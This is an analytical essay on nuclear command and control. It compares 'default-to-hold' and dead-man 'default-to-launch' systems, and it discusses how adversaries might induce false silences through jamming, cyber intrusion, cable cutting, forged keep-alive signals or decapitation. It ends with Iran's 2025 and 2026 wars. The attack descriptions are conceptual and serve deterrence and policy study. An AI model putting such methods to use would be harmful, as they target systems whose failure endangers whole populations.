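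An attacker who cuts the link to the capital transfers the launch decision to a substitute, and can make a mistake more likely by also cutting the substitute's other sources of information. Time is the best protection against both, as the 1983 British brief shows. Officials gave an airman the power to retaliate because his bombers could not wait, but did not give it to an admiral, whose submarines could wait. Commanders of the forces with the strongest case for delegation would therefore have the least time to find out whether the silence was real.

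## How a false silence can be made, and whether links can be protected

An override default takes effect only after the link to commanders fails, so some analysts worry more about the link than the default. Bracken writes that deterrence rests on capability, credibility and communications, and that governments neglect the last. Blair wanted nuclear powers to stay out of each other's nuclear networks. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that most writing on cyber threats to nuclear forces overlooks the network's layout, which determines how much an attacker gains by disabling any part of it.

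The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is roughly the chance of losing contact multiplied by the chance that the default is then wrong. Switching defaults changes how often a weapon does the wrong thing during a silence. A better link makes silences rarer, which helps a state with either default. But an adversary who wants a silence will attack the better link too, so it has to withstand deliberate attack as well as storms and worn-out equipment.

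### Four ways to break contact

Carol Ann Jones, a Pentagon specialist writing in a personal capacity, lists the main ways to attack a nuclear command network. Jones (2019), in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, includes jamming, false signals, cyberattacks, cut undersea cables, damaged satellites and killing the leader. Some of the effects are temporary and others permanent. She also asks whether the victim could find out who was responsible, and whether it would treat the disruption as a hostile act. The main methods differ as follows:

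| Attack | Reach | Duration | Can the victim tell it from a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jamming** | Receivers within range of the jammer | As long as the jammer keeps transmitting | Usually, because the noise is detectable and operators can trace it |
| **Cyberattack** | Systems the attacker has already entered, at any distance | Until operators repair the system or find a way around it | Often not at first |
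| **Physical cutting** | Everything that depends on the damaged cable, antenna or satellite | Until someone repairs or replaces it | Usually after an inspection, which is slow at sea and in orbit |
| **Decapitation** | Every unit waiting for those leaders | Until a successor takes charge | Easily in the capital, but not from a distant silo or submarine |

Jamming is the least deceptive method. According to Schneider, a jammer must transmit openly and within line of sight of its target. That is easy enough against drones near a front line, but much harder against aircraft and submarines that keep moving. Satellite links are more exposed because many of their ground stations stay in one place. Schneider considers cables the most secure links because an attacker has to reach them physically, although undersea cables are easier to reach than those on a state's own territory.

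A cyberattack is easier to disguise. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, has studied how such attacks could lead to nuclear war by mistake. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that a victim whose radar is bombed knows it is under attack, whereas a well-designed cyber weapon can make the loss of data look like a malfunction. Conversely, if a badly designed part fails during a crisis, operators may suspect an enemy, and they will be more tempted to do so if they would otherwise be blamed for the failure.

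Intruders can also stay hidden for some time. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform* (Oliveira, 2026) reported that the air force found hackers in its Cloud One system only during an upgrade. The system holds personnel, logistics and maintenance data, and missile-defense data from radar stations. Some staff lost their administrator rights during the investigation, and the disruption blocked updates and fixes. The case shows that the response to an intrusion can itself interrupt normal work, but it does not show that anyone could have stopped a launch order.

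Acton doubts that a cyberattack could be a "kill switch" that shuts down a nuclear command network for good. Given enough time, a state could find other ways to send its orders, including some that use no electronics. He thinks an attacker could at best get a "pause button", which would probably delay some forces longer than others. How much a pause achieves depends on what the force does by default when it loses contact. To prevent retaliation by a force that holds fire, an attacker has to destroy it before contact returns, but to trigger a dead-man system, the attacker only has to keep contact cut until the countdown ends.

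Decapitation causes a true loss of command if it kills the leaders, but a false one if it only isolates them, as the coup plotters of August 1991 isolated Gorbachev.

Ordinary failures can come so close together that they look like a coordinated attack. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. A software bug unnoticed since July helped bring down Microsoft 365. The Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide after a flood of network traffic destabilized aging equipment. If these failures had happened during a confrontation with Russia or China, an official might have suspected an attack.

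Even when an attack is real, the victim may blame the wrong attacker. Acton recalls that in February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

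### Tampered orders and forged signs of life

The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists four functions of the American command system, one of which is sending an "authenticated Presidential decision" to the forces. As long as the authentication codes stay secure, crews will notice a forged or altered order.

Authentication lets a crew detect an altered order, but the crew can then only discard the message and is left with no order. If messages were numbered, the crew could tell that it had missed one, but not what it contained. Headquarters could repeat the order until the crew confirmed receipt, but a submarine that answered would risk revealing its position, and repetition doesn't help while the channel is blocked.

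Bracken distinguishes messages that never arrive from messages that arrive with the wrong content, such as "don't fire" when the sender meant "fire". Computer scientists call the task of reaching agreement despite false messages the Byzantine Generals Problem. Authentication catches changes made to a message in transit, but not a mistake by the real sender or a false order from someone who has captured both the codes and the equipment.

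A dead-man system also has to authenticate its keep-alive signal. Suppose an attacker has killed the leaders of a state with such a system. The countdown will start when their signal stops, but the attacker can prevent the launch by forging the signal, so that the system treats a real loss of command as normal contact. Forging a signal is an attack designed to defeat default-to-hold systems, but here it would also work against a default-to-launch system.

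The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to Acton, it also made monitoring equipment show falsely normal readings, which made it harder for operators to work out why the centrifuges were failing. A forged keep-alive signal would similarly give a weapon a false indication that its command link was working. The comparison is limited, because falsifying a centrifuge plant's readings is probably much easier than forging a signal protected by military codes.

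The forger would also have to work for longer than someone trying to trigger a launch, who only has to block the signal for one full countdown. A forged signal has to begin before the countdown ends and continue until the attacker has destroyed the weapons or the victim's surviving officials have switched the system off, because the missiles launch if the signal fails for too long.

Designers can make forgery harder by requiring a new code in every signal, so that a recording of an earlier signal does not work. They also have to decide whether a computer or a person sends the signal. A computer that sends it automatically may go on doing so after everyone in the command post is dead, in which case the attacker has no need to forge anything. Requiring a person to act, as Minuteman crews do when they answer their six-hour prompt, prevents this but adds a cause of false silence, since people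 fall ill, evacuate buildings and forget.

### How long the countdown should run

A simple model illustrates how much a longer countdown helps against ordinary faults. Suppose a link has λ accidental outages a year and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so longer outages are rarer. The share that last longer than a countdown of length *T* is e^(−*T*/*m*), so the countdown runs out by accident λe^(−*T*/*m*) times a year.

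With 12 outages a year that last half an hour on average, a one-hour countdown would run out about 1.6 times a year. No state could accept a dead-man system like that. A six-hour countdown would run out about once in 14,000 years, making an accidental launch about 22,000 times less likely.

The figure for six hours depends heavily on what we assume about rare, long outages. Suppose one outage in a thousand has a more serious cause, such as a flood or a severed cable, and these outages last 12 hours on average. The six-hour countdown would then run out about once in 140 years. Engineers who had watched the link for a decade would have seen around 120 outages, probably none of them serious, so they would have little evidence of the risk.

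That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who can keep the link down until the countdown ends. The extra hours still help against an attacker who has to keep acting, such as one using a jammer, because the victim can search for the jammer while it transmits. They help much less against a cut undersea cable, which stays cut after the attacker leaves.

### Two false signs from one intrusion

Designers can also require a second sign of attack, as in Perimeter, which checked for nuclear explosions as well as lost contact. As another illustration, suppose ordinary faults cause a false silence in one year out of 100 and a false reading of a nuclear explosion in one year out of 10,000. If the faults are independent, both happen in the same year about once in a million years, and even then rarely at the same moment.

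Now suppose that an intruder in the network causes the silence and has a 10 percent chance of also falsifying the explosion readings. The chance of both in a given year is then 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. The one-in-10,000 figure doesn't apply here, because it described accidents. Even if intruders caused only one false silence in ten, the two signs would appear together about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than if the faults were independent.

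Checking the sensors more often for ordinary faults would barely change this result, because most of it comes from the intruder. The state would have to reduce the 10 percent by giving the sensors separate cables, software, suppliers and maintenance staff. Modern warning networks tend to become less separated. Schneider describes many kinds of sensors feeding a few large processing centers, where an intruder might reach several sources of evidence at once.

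### Spare links

*Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, then head of the US Space Force, on the appeal of redundancy. He asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down to disable nuclear command if he spread it across 400 of them.

The United States had been moving toward fewer links for years. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* cites Acton's finding that two satellite systems carried nuclear orders in the 1980s and 1990s, but the country was coming to rely on a single system of four satellites. The United States had also closed one of its two radio networks for reaching missile submarines. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, attributes the loss of redundancy to cost-cutting after the Cold War.

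Four hundred satellites would be hard to shoot down one at a time, but they would offer less protection against a single event that affected many of them. Edelman notes reports that Russia might explode a nuclear weapon in space to disable American satellites, including those that provide early warning. A war-gaming study described by Livingstone (2026), in *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says*, found that the United States has no tested response to such an explosion. If all 400 satellites ran the same software, they might also share a flaw that an attacker could exploit without an explosion.

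Spare links also create problems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, explain that the armed services added backup equipment over several decades, often through separate programs, which made a surprise attack harder but the whole network more complex. They question whether anyone has tested all of the internet-like networks to which the Pentagon is now moving nuclear communications under the conditions of a nuclear war.

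With several links, the designers must decide how many have to deliver the same message before the crew acts on it. Suppose there are three links, and an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of blocking each and a 1 percent chance of forging an acceptable message on each. If the crew will act on a message from any one link, the attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of blocking a real order and about a 3 percent chance of getting a forged one accepted. If the crew requires two matching messages, the chance of forgery falls to about 0.03 percent, but the chance of blocking rises to 2.8 percent. The American navy accepted a similar trade-off when it told submarine crews to confirm unexpected launch orders through a second source.

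The same choice has different consequences for a dead-man system. If a keep-alive signal on any one of three links stops the countdown, a false silence is very unlikely, but someone who wants to prevent retaliation can try to forge the signal on any of them. If the system needs the signal on two links, forgery is harder, but an attacker who wants to cause a launch has to block only two of the three.

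### The shape of the network

Schneider's analysis starts from two kinds of network. In one, most traffic passes through a few large hubs, which makes control quick and simple, but losing a hub can bring down much of the network. The other has many small points joined by many paths. It is harder to control, but it can lose many points at random and keep working, as the internet does. An attacker would choose which points to hit, so a network that survives random losses may still be vulnerable at a few places.

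The danger Schneider predicts depends on whether the network has a few hubs or many small points, and on whether nuclear and conventional forces share it. A few hubs that serve only nuclear forces give an enemy the strongest reason for a deliberate first strike, because the enemy can be fairly sure what it will disable. If conventional forces share those hubs, an enemy may attack the hubs to win a conventional battle, and the victim may conclude that its nuclear weapons are the target. A shared network of many small points is so complicated that accidents become the main danger. Schneider thinks a network of many small points that serves only nuclear forces would resist cyberattack best but be the least efficient and most expensive.

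These are hypotheses drawn from network theory. Outsiders cannot test these hypotheses properly because the layouts of real nuclear networks are secret. But they help to explain why repairing the link does not remove the always/never dilemma. States limit how many people and places can order a launch, to prevent an unauthorized one. According to Schneider, the points that issue these orders are essential, few and thinly connected, and losing them could disable the whole network. Adding more would make the network harder to silence but also give more people the means to start a war.

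Schneider considers command posts very difficult targets for a cyberattack and expects attackers to have more success with false data. If analysts discover that someone has altered a few reports, they may stop trusting the rest, particularly when an algorithm has combined them in ways none of the analysts fully understands. She fears that leaders who distrust their information would put weapons on alert and pass authority to lower ranks, and that a minor disruption could then lead to an accidental launch.

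That ranking of dangers assumes that people make the decision. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, whereas crude blocking would be enough to trigger a system that fires on silence alone.

States can duplicate their hubs, which Schneider calls the safest and most expensive option, or spend less and defend the existing hubs more heavily. The risk of relying on heavier defenses is hard to measure, because nobody can prove that they will keep out every attacker. Matteucci would assume that attackers will get in. If the United States cannot afford to protect its whole network, she recommends defending a "thin line" of the most important systems and employing permanent teams to attack those systems and find their weaknesses. She also wants commanders to prepare for crises in which they do not know who is attacking.

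Bracken trusts practice more than software. He writes that on 11 September 2001, the plan for protecting the country's leaders conflicted with a nuclear exercise that nobody had connected with it. The exercise called for loading live warheads onto bombers at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which was also the base chosen to refuel the president's aircraft. That coincidence would have seemed implausible in a war game. Drills that allow for such confusion would help a default-to-hold force, because its people can improvise, but they would help a dead-man system much less, because it follows its rule however well the staff have practiced.

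### Leaving the other side's links alone

No state can make its own links completely safe, so each also depends on restraint by its rivals. In a 2017 article reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, Blair called for agreement with America's rivals on what hackers must not touch. He wrote that the "reddest line" should put nuclear networks off limits. He added that the United States buys much of its hardware and software from commercial suppliers, and that these products could contain malicious code before they reach a nuclear network.

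Bracken's proposal is more modest and stops short of a ban. He wants military planners to distinguish attacks meant to destroy an enemy's communications from attacks on other targets that also damage communications. American planners already estimate how many civilians an attack will kill and report the figure to their superiors, and Bracken wants them to treat damage to communications similarly. He worries that civilian leaders may approve a "conventional" strike without knowing that it will also cut a nuclear command link.

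His rule would probably prevent some reckless attacks, which could make induced silences less common. But it depends on the attacker's intentions, which the victim cannot see, so it does not help the victim interpret the silences that still occur.

A ban on cyber intrusion would have to either cover or exempt spying. Most cyberattacks depend on an earlier intrusion to prepare for them, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a network's operators often cannot tell such an intrusion from espionage. Attackers could therefore prepare under cover of spying if the ban exempted it. But nuclear powers have a good defensive reason to spy on each other's forces, which is to learn whether an attack is coming, and a ban that covered spying would require them to give up some of that warning.

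Acton still thinks an agreement might work. Inspectors could not verify it, but each state would scan its own networks and could respond in kind if it caught an intruder. He cites the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Three years later, an American counterintelligence agency reported less Chinese activity than before the agreement. The example shows that governments sometimes keep promises about secret operations, but that promise concerned companies' profits, and a government that expects a nuclear attack has a much stronger reason to break its word.

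States could take some steps without an agreement. Acton would require the president to approve any cyber operation that directly affects another country's nuclear forces or command network, and would require planners to offer at least one alternative that does not affect either. Jones suggests that nuclear powers discuss their command systems, because a government that refuses to talk about its warheads may find command systems less threatening to discuss. Acton concedes that his proposals almost certainly fall far short of solving the problem.

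### Links that also serve conventional war

Nuclear links are hard to put off limits mainly because many of them also carry conventional messages. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warned that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten shared command equipment in space or far from the likely battlefields. He calls an attack "incidental" if it aims to weaken an enemy's conventional forces but also damages the nuclear command network. In a war with the United States, China or Russia might attack a communications satellite to confuse American ships and aircraft, and also sever a channel that carries nuclear orders.

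American early-warning satellites and radars watch for nuclear missiles, and their data also helps missile defenses. If Washington found that someone was interfering with its early-warning system, Acton writes, it might conclude that Russia wanted to weaken those defenses before launching a nuclear attack. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the American government explicitly threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks an enemy might dismiss it as bluster.

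New weapons may draw more equipment into conventional fighting. Ground-based radars have trouble detecting hypersonic gliders in time, so satellites are probably the best existing way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys gliders with conventional warheads, Russia will almost inevitably use its early-warning satellites to watch for them. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even though Russia also needs them to detect a nuclear strike.

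Attacking a shared satellite is the most plausible way for a state to cause a false silence unintentionally. A dead-man system that relied on the satellite would start its countdown whether the attacker was trying to kill the leadership or to stop a convoy. A default-to-hold force would wait, though its leaders might be tempted to fire first if they feared losing control of it.

In *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, 2021), Acton and MacDonald propose keep-out zones around the most important satellites. A zone would not stop a determined attacker, but it would give the victim time to try to evade the attack. It would also reduce false alarms, because operators routinely move satellites, and during a war such a move could look like the start of an attack on nuclear command. Acton and MacDonald want the United States, China and Russia to negotiate the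 zones in peacetime, because agreement would be nearly impossible once a war had begun.

According to a commentary in 19FortyFive, armed forces would be unlikely to comply with a ban on attacking nuclear satellites. Such a ban would require states to separate their nuclear and conventional communications, and commanders would be reluctant to spare satellites that were helping to kill their own troops. Acton sees the same problem with rules for cyberspace, because negotiators would have to agree on which shared systems the rules covered.

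Separating the networks would make a ban easier to define, but it would be expensive. If Schneider is right, it could also make a first strike more tempting by showing the enemy exactly which links to cut. A separate network would therefore also need many paths, which is the most expensive design she considers. Even then, the separation might be incomplete. Acton notes that every nuclear power except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these could connect the two networks.

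States could also reduce their need to attack shared links. The United States and its allies keep few troops in the Baltic states and plan to reinforce them quickly if Russia invades. Acton expects that American forces would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command links, to gain time for the reinforcements. A larger permanent force in the region would make those strikes less necessary, although Russia would certainly regard it as a provocation.

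## Which attackers each default tempts

A hold default mainly tempts an enemy planning a first strike, and a launch default mainly tempts someone who wants to start a war. The strength of the temptation depends on what the attacker could gain and the chance of punishment.

### The enemy planning a first strike

Suppose an enemy is considering an attack on a state whose weapons hold fire by default when their command link is cut. Let *G* be the enemy's gain if nobody retaliates, *L* its loss if somebody does, and *r* the chance of retaliation despite the cut link. On average, the attack is worth (1 − *r*) × *G* − *r* × *L*. If not attacking is worth zero, attacking is the better choice only if *r* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

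With *G* = 1 and *L* = 99, the threshold is 1 percent, so the enemy must be more than 99 percent sure that no order to retaliate will get through. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the threshold is 10 percent. If the Pentagon's 1961 estimate of American vulnerability was right and nobody else could have ordered retaliation, *r*, the chance that an order would get through, was 10 percent or less, low enough to tempt an enemy with the higher threshold. A flying command post with an even chance of surviving would have raised *r* far above either threshold.

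Denis Healey, a British defense minister during the Cold War, thought that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter a Soviet attack, but that reassuring America's allies took 95 percent. In the formula, a 5 percent threshold means that Soviet leaders thought they would lose 19 times as much from retaliation as they could gain without it. Healey was talking about American willingness to retaliate, not whether the orders would arrive. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) disputes that his rule still holds.

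American planners considered attacks of this kind. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe papers an East German intelligence officer obtained on the Canopy Wing program. The papers proposed blocking Soviet communications just before an attack to prevent a counterattack, and replacing real orders with false ones in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have done this without also striking the Soviet weapons. The method could work only once, because Soviet officers would then have restored contact, expected an attack and closed the gaps.

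The model treats *L* as a single number, although retaliation may be partial. It also leaves out that the enemy acts on its own estimate of *r*, which may be far too low because nobody can rehearse the complete isolation of another country's nuclear forces. The most important omission is fear, because an enemy that expects to be struck anyway expects a loss from waiting rather than zero.

Let *s* be the enemy's estimate of the chance that it will be struck first if it waits, and *B* its loss if that happens. Striking now is worthwhile if *r* is below (*G* + *s* × *B*)/(*G* + *L*). For the cautious enemy with *G* = 1 and *L* = 99, if *B* is 100 and *s* is one in five, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 21 percent. Even if it had nothing to gain from the war, it would strike whenever it put the chance of retaliation below about 20 percent. A hold default is therefore much more dangerous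 in a crisis than in peacetime. Lindsay thinks a surprise attack in peacetime "strains credibility", however confident the attacker is of disabling the victim's command network.

### Who can still exploit a launch default

A launch default removes most of this temptation. If *r* is 95 percent, the same cautious enemy would strike only if it thought the chance of being struck first was above 94 percent. To improve its odds, it would have to forge the keep-alive signal or destroy the weapons before the countdown ended.

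For a third party planning a catalytic attack, *r* is only the chance that someone identifies and punishes it, because the missiles will be fired at somebody else. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who sees signs of an attack but cannot be sure who is responsible. In the model, attackers hide behind whichever rival looks most suspicious. If the defender blamed every attack on the same rival, everyone else could attack without fear of punishment. A dead-man design with a fixed list of targets creates the same problem, because it retaliates against those targets whoever attacked.

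Attackers already disguise cyberattacks as someone else's. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence attacked computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and routed the attack through North Korean addresses. North Korea was easy to suspect because it had a record of similar attacks. But disrupting a sports event is much easier than cutting a nuclear command link, and Lindsay notes that anyone trying to start a nuclear war between others would need a reason to expect to benefit from it.

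An insider may have both access and a motive. To start a war with weapons that default to hold, an insider has to produce an order that crews will accept. This has not always been as hard as the public assumed. In 1993 Blair wrote that the American and Russian military establishments held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although many people believed the codes had to come from the presidents. If the weapons default to launch, the insider doesn't need any codes and only has to stop a message from going out. A rule that two people must act together prevents either one from sending a false order alone, but it also lets either one stop the keep-alive signal by refusing to take part.

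Some intruders could trigger a launch by accident. Lindsay points out that even the best hackers make mistakes. A spy who accidentally breaks the link to a default-to-hold force causes an outage, but the same mistake would start a dead-man system's countdown. The spy may well work for the country the missiles are aimed at, since that country has the strongest reason to watch them.

A countdown that officers can override offers some protection against mistakes, but only if they use the override. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defense system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it and did not intervene.

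### How the defender should compare them

A defender choosing between the two defaults has to weigh the decapitation attacks that a launch default prevents against the false launches it causes. If an attack and a false launch are equally bad, the launch default helps only if it prevents more attacks than it causes false launches.

Suppose a state with a hold default would suffer one decapitation attack in 1,000 years, and a launch default would deter nine out of ten such attacks. The launch default would then prevent 0.9 attacks in 1,000 years, so it would be worth having only if it caused fewer than 0.9 false launches in that time. The six-hour countdown in the earlier example, with its rare long outages, ran out by accident about once in 140 years. It would cause roughly seven false launches in 1,000 years, about eight times as many as the state could justify. That figure covers only ordinary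 faults. Third parties, insiders and clumsy spies would add to it.

A launch default can prevent only attacks that would otherwise have happened, however frightening it is, so its advocates have to show that decapitation is a serious and fairly frequent danger. If a hold default would invite an attack every 20 years, the same launch-default system would prevent 45 attacks in 1,000 years while causing about seven false launches, and it would clearly be the better choice.

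A false launch may be worse than the attack the system is meant to prevent, because the country it hits would probably fire back and two countries would suffer instead of one. If it is twice as bad, the system has to prevent more than two attacks for each false launch it causes to do more good than harm. A backup command post is a third option. It deters some attacks by raising *r*, and it doesn't fire when it loses contact.

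Successful deterrence also makes each launch harder to justify. In the earlier illustration, about 99 silences in 100 were false. If a launch default deters nine attacks in ten, that rises to about 999 in 1,000. Baliga and colleagues find something similar in their model. A defender who can commit in advance to retaliate deters more attacks, but should not promise to retaliate more often after every warning sign, because some of those signs are more likely to be false alarms once attackers become more cautious.

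### What to tell the enemy

Deterrence depends on the enemy's estimate of *r*, the chance of retaliation. A secret launch default raises the true chance without changing that estimate, so it can produce the worst outcome, in which the enemy strikes because it expects no retaliation and the system then launches. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) makes the same objection to keeping a Soviet dead hand secret.

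The Soviet government told almost nobody about Perimeter. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, reports that Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator when the system was created, never heard about it from his own side. Neither did George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency. The Soviets kept it secret partly because they feared the United States would work out how to disable it. Yarynich later suggested that publicizing Perimeter might let it deter future enemies.

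By contrast, the United States told the Soviet Union about its Looking Glass command aircraft. This was fairly safe because the aircraft relayed orders and did not launch anything when it lost contact. An enemy who knew about it might be better able to plan to shoot it down, but would not learn how to start a war by faking a loss of contact.

The owner of a launch default has to decide how much to reveal. Announcing that the system exists may be enough to deter a direct enemy. Describing the trigger also lets rivals know what they must not damage by accident. But a third party would learn what to fake to provoke a launch and, if the countdown is published, how long the outage must last. A direct enemy would also learn how long it has to destroy the weapons after killing their commanders. A state could obscure this by announcing that the countdown is random, say between 6 and 48 hours. A direct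 enemy would then have to finish within 6 hours to be safe, while someone faking an outage might have to sustain it for 48.

To be deterred, rivals must also believe that they will be safe if they do not attack. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, deterrence depends on how much attacking raises a rival's chance of suffering retaliation. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds three times in four after an attack, but also one time in four when nobody has attacked. Even if the defender retaliated after every alarm, attacking would raise the chance of retaliation by only 50 percentage points, from 25 to 75 percent. So although a launch default is certain to respond to an alarm, a reputation for false alarms would weaken its deterrent effect.

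Convincing the enemy that the system is real may also be difficult. A state can show a missile in a parade, but automatic launch depends on software and settings that look the same from outside whether or not they are switched on. Letting foreign inspectors examine them would reveal how to defeat the system.

Limited evidence suggests that people find automated threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. The wording of the warning varied between participants. All three groups provided some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective if an automated system, rather than people, would carry it out, but the results were inconsistent. The public samples, but not the politicians, also expected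 automation to cause more accidents.

The experiments concerned an aggressor's threat in an imaginary crisis, so they provide little direct evidence about deterring decapitation. But they suggest that a launch default could tempt its owner as well as its enemies, because a government that thinks automation makes its threats more believable may use it to demand concessions.

Publicizing a dead-man system could also make it harder to tell whether a launch was deliberate. Thompson mentions an American defense official in the 1970s who imagined a Soviet leader ordering a small strike, then using the emergency hotline to blame it on a renegade. The owner of a known dead-man system could blame the machine in the same way. Because that excuse is available, the victim would have less reason to believe the owner if the machine really had fired by mistake.

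### The advantage that nobody can reveal

An attacker that has found a secret way to block an enemy's launch orders has trouble using it as a threat. If it reveals exactly how the method works, the enemy will repair the weakness, but if it makes only a vague claim, the enemy may take it for a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A state can display its missiles, by contrast, because knowing about them does little to help an enemy stop them.

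Suppose two nuclear states are quarreling over an island. One has secretly penetrated the other's command network and puts the chance of retaliation at 5 percent, while the other still puts it at 95 percent. The intruder sees little reason to back down, and the victim sees none because it thinks an attack would be suicidal for the intruder. Each may keep escalating because it expects the other to yield. If both knew the true situation, the victim would probably compromise. The intruder could also be wrong about its advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many wargame players given such an opening used it.

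What happens in a crisis depends on whether anyone has really penetrated the network and on what the victim discovers. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the following results:

| The victim finds | Network intact | Network penetrated |
|---|---|---|
| **No intrusion** | Deterrence works as usual | War becomes more likely, because only the intruder knows that the balance has shifted |
| **An intrusion it cannot repair** | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire before it loses control | The intruder can briefly extract concessions, or the victim may fire before it loses control |
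| **An intrusion it repairs** | Mistrust grows over an attack that never happened | The old balance returns, but mistrust grows |

A victim may wrongly conclude that its network has been compromised because its detection system made an error, or because a rival planted false signs to make it doubt its own weapons.

Gartzke and Lindsay consider the danger greatest when a country with strong cyber forces confronts one with a small nuclear arsenal, as when the United States confronts North Korea. The stronger country wants a secret way to limit the damage if war comes, but having one makes war more likely. Lindsay later listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and ranked this one the most dangerous, despite the difficulty of the attack, because it could lead even clear-thinking leaders to escalate.

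A launch default would give a direct enemy reason to switch from blocking orders to forging the keep-alive signal or, as Lindsay suggests for a doomsday device, disconnecting the sensors that detect an attack. The enemy would have to keep either ability secret to avoid losing it. Meanwhile, the owner might take greater risks than it would with a hold default, believing that retaliation was guaranteed.

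### Wearing down the operators

An enemy that cannot defeat a launch default may be able to pressure the system's owner into switching it off. Suppose the system launches after six hours without contact. The enemy cuts contact for four hours, lets it return, and does the same a few weeks later. Each time, officials spend those hours wondering whether their own missiles are about to start a war. They may lengthen the countdown to three days, but that would give the enemy three days to destroy the weapons after a real decapitation strike. If they switch the system off, the force defaults to hold, and the enemy can paralyze it by cutting the link.

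This tactic is hypothetical, but the model by Baliga and colleagues supports the reasoning behind it. When false alarms become more common, each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender retaliates less and attackers become bolder. In the illustration where about one silence in 100 is real, an enemy that added a false silence every month would cut that share to about one in 12,000. A dead-man system would still respond to silence in the same way, but its owners would take the change into account.

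The enemy takes a large risk each time it interrupts the signal, because it is the likely target if the countdown runs out. If each interruption has a 1 percent chance of lasting too long, 50 interruptions have about a 40 percent chance of causing at least one launch. The tactic makes sense only for an enemy that knows the length of the countdown and can restore contact reliably, which is a strong reason to keep that length secret.

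Each interruption also gives engineers a chance to find the cause. A hidden software flaw might work only once or twice before they repair it, so jamming would suit the tactic better. But jamming is easier to trace, and an owner that knows who is responsible may conclude that an attack is coming and shorten the countdown instead.

Repeated outages do less immediate harm to a default-to-hold force, because its crews wait for contact to return. Over time, crews may grow so used to outages that they are slow to recognize a real attack. Leaders may also fear that the force will be unable to respond, and give more subordinates authority to launch on their own. An enemy trying to weaken retaliation could then face more people able to order it.

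## Iran in 2025 and 2026: two responses to the loss of commanders

Israel opened a war on Iran in June 2025 by killing the people who ran its armed forces. Iran retaliated late, and with far fewer missiles than it had reportedly planned. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States opened another war the same way, killing more leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired at Israel and several other countries within hours. Between the two wars, Iranian leaders had told more of their subordinates what to do if they lost contact.

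The weapons were conventional missiles and drones, and people decided when to fire them. Bombs were falling on Iranian bases, so nobody had to infer from a lost radio link that a war had begun. The two wars can therefore help show whether killing commanders paralyzes a force, but they provide very little evidence about whether a machine should treat a lost link as a reason to fire.

### June 2025: a late reply with too few missiles

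*Iran Update Special Edition* (Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld, 2025) lists the senior officers whom Israel killed in the first hours of 13 June. They included Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the general staff, and Gholam Ali Rashid, who led the wartime operations headquarters. Israel also killed Hossein Salami, the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the regime and controls its ballistic missiles, and Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who ran the Guards' missile and drone arm, the Aerospace Force. The list wrongly included Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani, who survived until the 2026 war, so early reports of deaths can be unreliable even for analysts watching from a safe distance.

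Two days before Israel attacked, Iran had said it was ready for an "immediate counterstrike" with hundreds of ballistic missiles. Instead, about six hours after the first Israeli strikes, it launched just over 100 drones, and Israel reportedly shot down all of them. Iran already knew that drones were too slow to get through by themselves. It had tried them against Israel in April 2024 and left them out of its next attack that October. Parry and colleagues therefore doubted that Iran had chosen to send only drones. Israel had built a secret drone base inside Iran and used it to disable missile launchers near Tehran. Iran launched no missiles until that night.

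Two members of the Guards told the New York Times that Iran had planned to launch 1,000 ballistic missiles. By the next morning, it had fired about 200. Parry, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition*, attributed the shortfall to the destruction of launchers and silos. The Guards members likewise said that strikes on their bases had stopped them from moving missiles quickly from storage to launchpads.

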